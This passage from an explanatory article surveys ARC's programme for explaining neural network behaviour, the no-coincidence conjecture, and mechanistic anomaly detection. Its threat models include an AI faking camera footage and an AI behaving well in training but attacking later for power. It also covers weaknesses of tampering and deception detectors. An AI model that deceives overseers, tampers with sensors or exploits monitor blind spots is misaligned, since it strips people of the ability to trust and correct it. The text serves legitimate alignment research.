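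Now suppose another network gives the same answers using a general method. If describing the method takes 60 bits, and the method has a 99 per cent chance of getting each answer right, the remaining surprise is 1,000 × −log₂ 0.99, or about 14.5 bits. This brings the total down from 1,000 bits to about 75. In ARC's worked example, a small logic circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and the best explanation takes 23 bits.

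When somebody asks a new question, we can use the second network's method to estimate whether its answer will be right, but we can't use the table's first 1,000 entries to estimate whether a 1,001st would be. So ARC's method can distinguish a lucky table from a network with a general method. It can't detect the difference in warrant between the lucky table and an identical one that somebody copied from an encyclopedia.

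Not every lucky success needs an explanation. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of about 1,000 possibilities, the number that ten bits can specify, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true. We should expect about ten of them to be true for no particular reason. Similarly, researchers found networks by drawing random weights until one classified 16 images correctly. With enough draws, a network that only guesses will succeed, so a success doesn't by itself show that the network has a general method. The number of draws, which is part of the network's history, affects how strongly we should expect to find such a method, but whether the network has one depends on its weights. The networks also did well on new images, which is evidence that many of them had one.

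ARC is more interested in coincidences too large to attribute to luck. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which holds roughly that if an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a restricted version of this principle as an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit C maps every string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits, and never maps two different strings to the same one. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

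This would be an extraordinary accident. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have one chance in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros too, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about one in 10^445. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

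1. For every C that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts C and π.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The advice acts as the explanation. "Polynomial" means that the length of the advice and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so the explanation is fairly short and quick to check. The second condition lets V accept a few circuits that lack the property, so the explanation need not be a proof. Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a slightly weaker version, together with a further assumption, would imply much stronger versions.

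The first condition applies to every circuit with the property, including one that lightning assembled by chance. If the conjecture is true, every circuit that has the property has it for a reason. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that ARC generated small circuits with the property using a method a reader had suggested, and that their structure made the property obvious. This is encouraging, but large circuits could be different.

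We don't need the conjecture for an exact duplicate of a trained network. If researchers can explain the original's accuracy from its weights and the reference distribution, the same explanation applies to the duplicate, because both have the same weights. The duplicate's existence is an astonishing coincidence, but given that it exists, its accuracy is no more of a coincidence than the original's. In Hinton and colleagues' terms, the two also have the same mapping from inputs to outputs, but ARC requires more. If a lookup table had the same mapping, its accuracy would have a different explanation, and it might fail for different reasons when someone altered it.

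### Finding the explanation

An explanation may exist even if nobody can find it. Someone who multiplies two very large primes knows the factors of the result, but someone who writes down the same number by chance may never discover them. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named the search for explanations as the main technical risk in its plan.

Training history could help with this search. ARC plans to build the explanation during training, adjusting it as the weights change, so that it never has to explain a finished network from scratch. A network that arose by accident has no training steps to follow, but if it duplicates a trained network, researchers can reuse the explanation they already have for that one. As with the formerly bilingual student, history is only evidence about the weights.

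Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of the plan. One of his worries is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama", and the full explanation includes an American election outside the network. ARC would have to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also accepted without explanation that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation would be useless for detecting deception.

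Another danger is that the explanation includes more than the model knows. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might then rediscover gravity, which the model doesn't know about, instead of reaching the part of the network that conceals a plan.

In a second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi predicts frequent false alarms. Suppose a burglar uses a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He doubts that any method would class this as normal but tampering with the cameras as abnormal. He also points out that an AI that always does whatever will bring it power may behave well in training and attack later for the same reason.

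ARC had considered a different test for tampering, which removes half the steps from a plan and checks whether the cameras still agree. If the plan was honest, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras should still agree about whether it is there. Half of a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. The test goes wrong when a thief tries to tamper with every camera and an honest AI protects them all. Removing half of the AI's steps will make the cameras disagree, so the honest plan fails the test. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

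A researcher who had since returned to ARC answered some of these worries in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's first post. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about the data, preferably the simplest ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about text, whereas the fact that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. For a table of random answers, the shortest account is the table itself. This makes the boundary clearer in principle, but the researcher acknowledged that separating facts about the data from the workings of a model still needs work and isn't ARC's current priority.

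### Detectors on quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler form of anomaly detection that doesn't need explanations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used the question sets on which Mallen and colleagues had trained models to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. They replaced each name with a set of 16, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising one name. They then fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

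The reference distribution contained only easy questions with Alice-like names, although the models had trained on both Alice-like and Bob-like names. Bob's errors were therefore part of the models' training history but not of their normal behaviour. If the researchers had included Bob-like prompts in the reference distribution, the same models would have had two normal ways of answering.

A typical detector measured how far a model's activations on a new prompt were from their average on the reference distribution, allowing for how much they usually vary. Johnston and colleagues used the same kind of score as Mallen and colleagues, this time to measure how well a detector ranked Bob-like prompts above Alice-like ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, this detector scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. No detector worked well on every model and task. The average over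 all detectors was above 0.96 on both models for squaring numbers, but for judging the sentiment of a text it was 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would give different ones. So they seem to respond to how the model treats a prompt, not just to whether its answer is wrong. But the extra names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that with only two names the detectors had relied partly on the names themselves. These results provide little evidence about whether ARC's method would work, since unusual activity is not the same as a failed explanation. A network adding larger numbers than it ever has before may have unusual activations but still use its normal method.

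### ARC's programme in 2026

Christiano, who had left ARC, returned in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks isn't much harder than training them, which he thinks is less than 50 per cent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

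People could not read the explanations Christiano has in mind, which would never contain a statement like "the model knows that the diamond is gone". ARC would use them to estimate the answers to questions about what will happen. For example, if a chess network stopped trying to win, its estimated probability of winning would fall, even though nothing in the explanation mentioned trying. The vault's owner could similarly ask how likely she would be to find the diamond missing if she opened the case. This wouldn't help if a thief had left a replica good enough to fool her even after she opened it. Christiano still thinks that for such cases ARC will need to refer to the causes of what people observe, as he proposed in 2022. ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanations at all seems likely to be harder.

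So far, ARC can't fully explain even the simplest networks it has studied, a collection called AlgZoo. One of them has only 432 weights. A reader replied that his software calculates that network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but he has kept the code private. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
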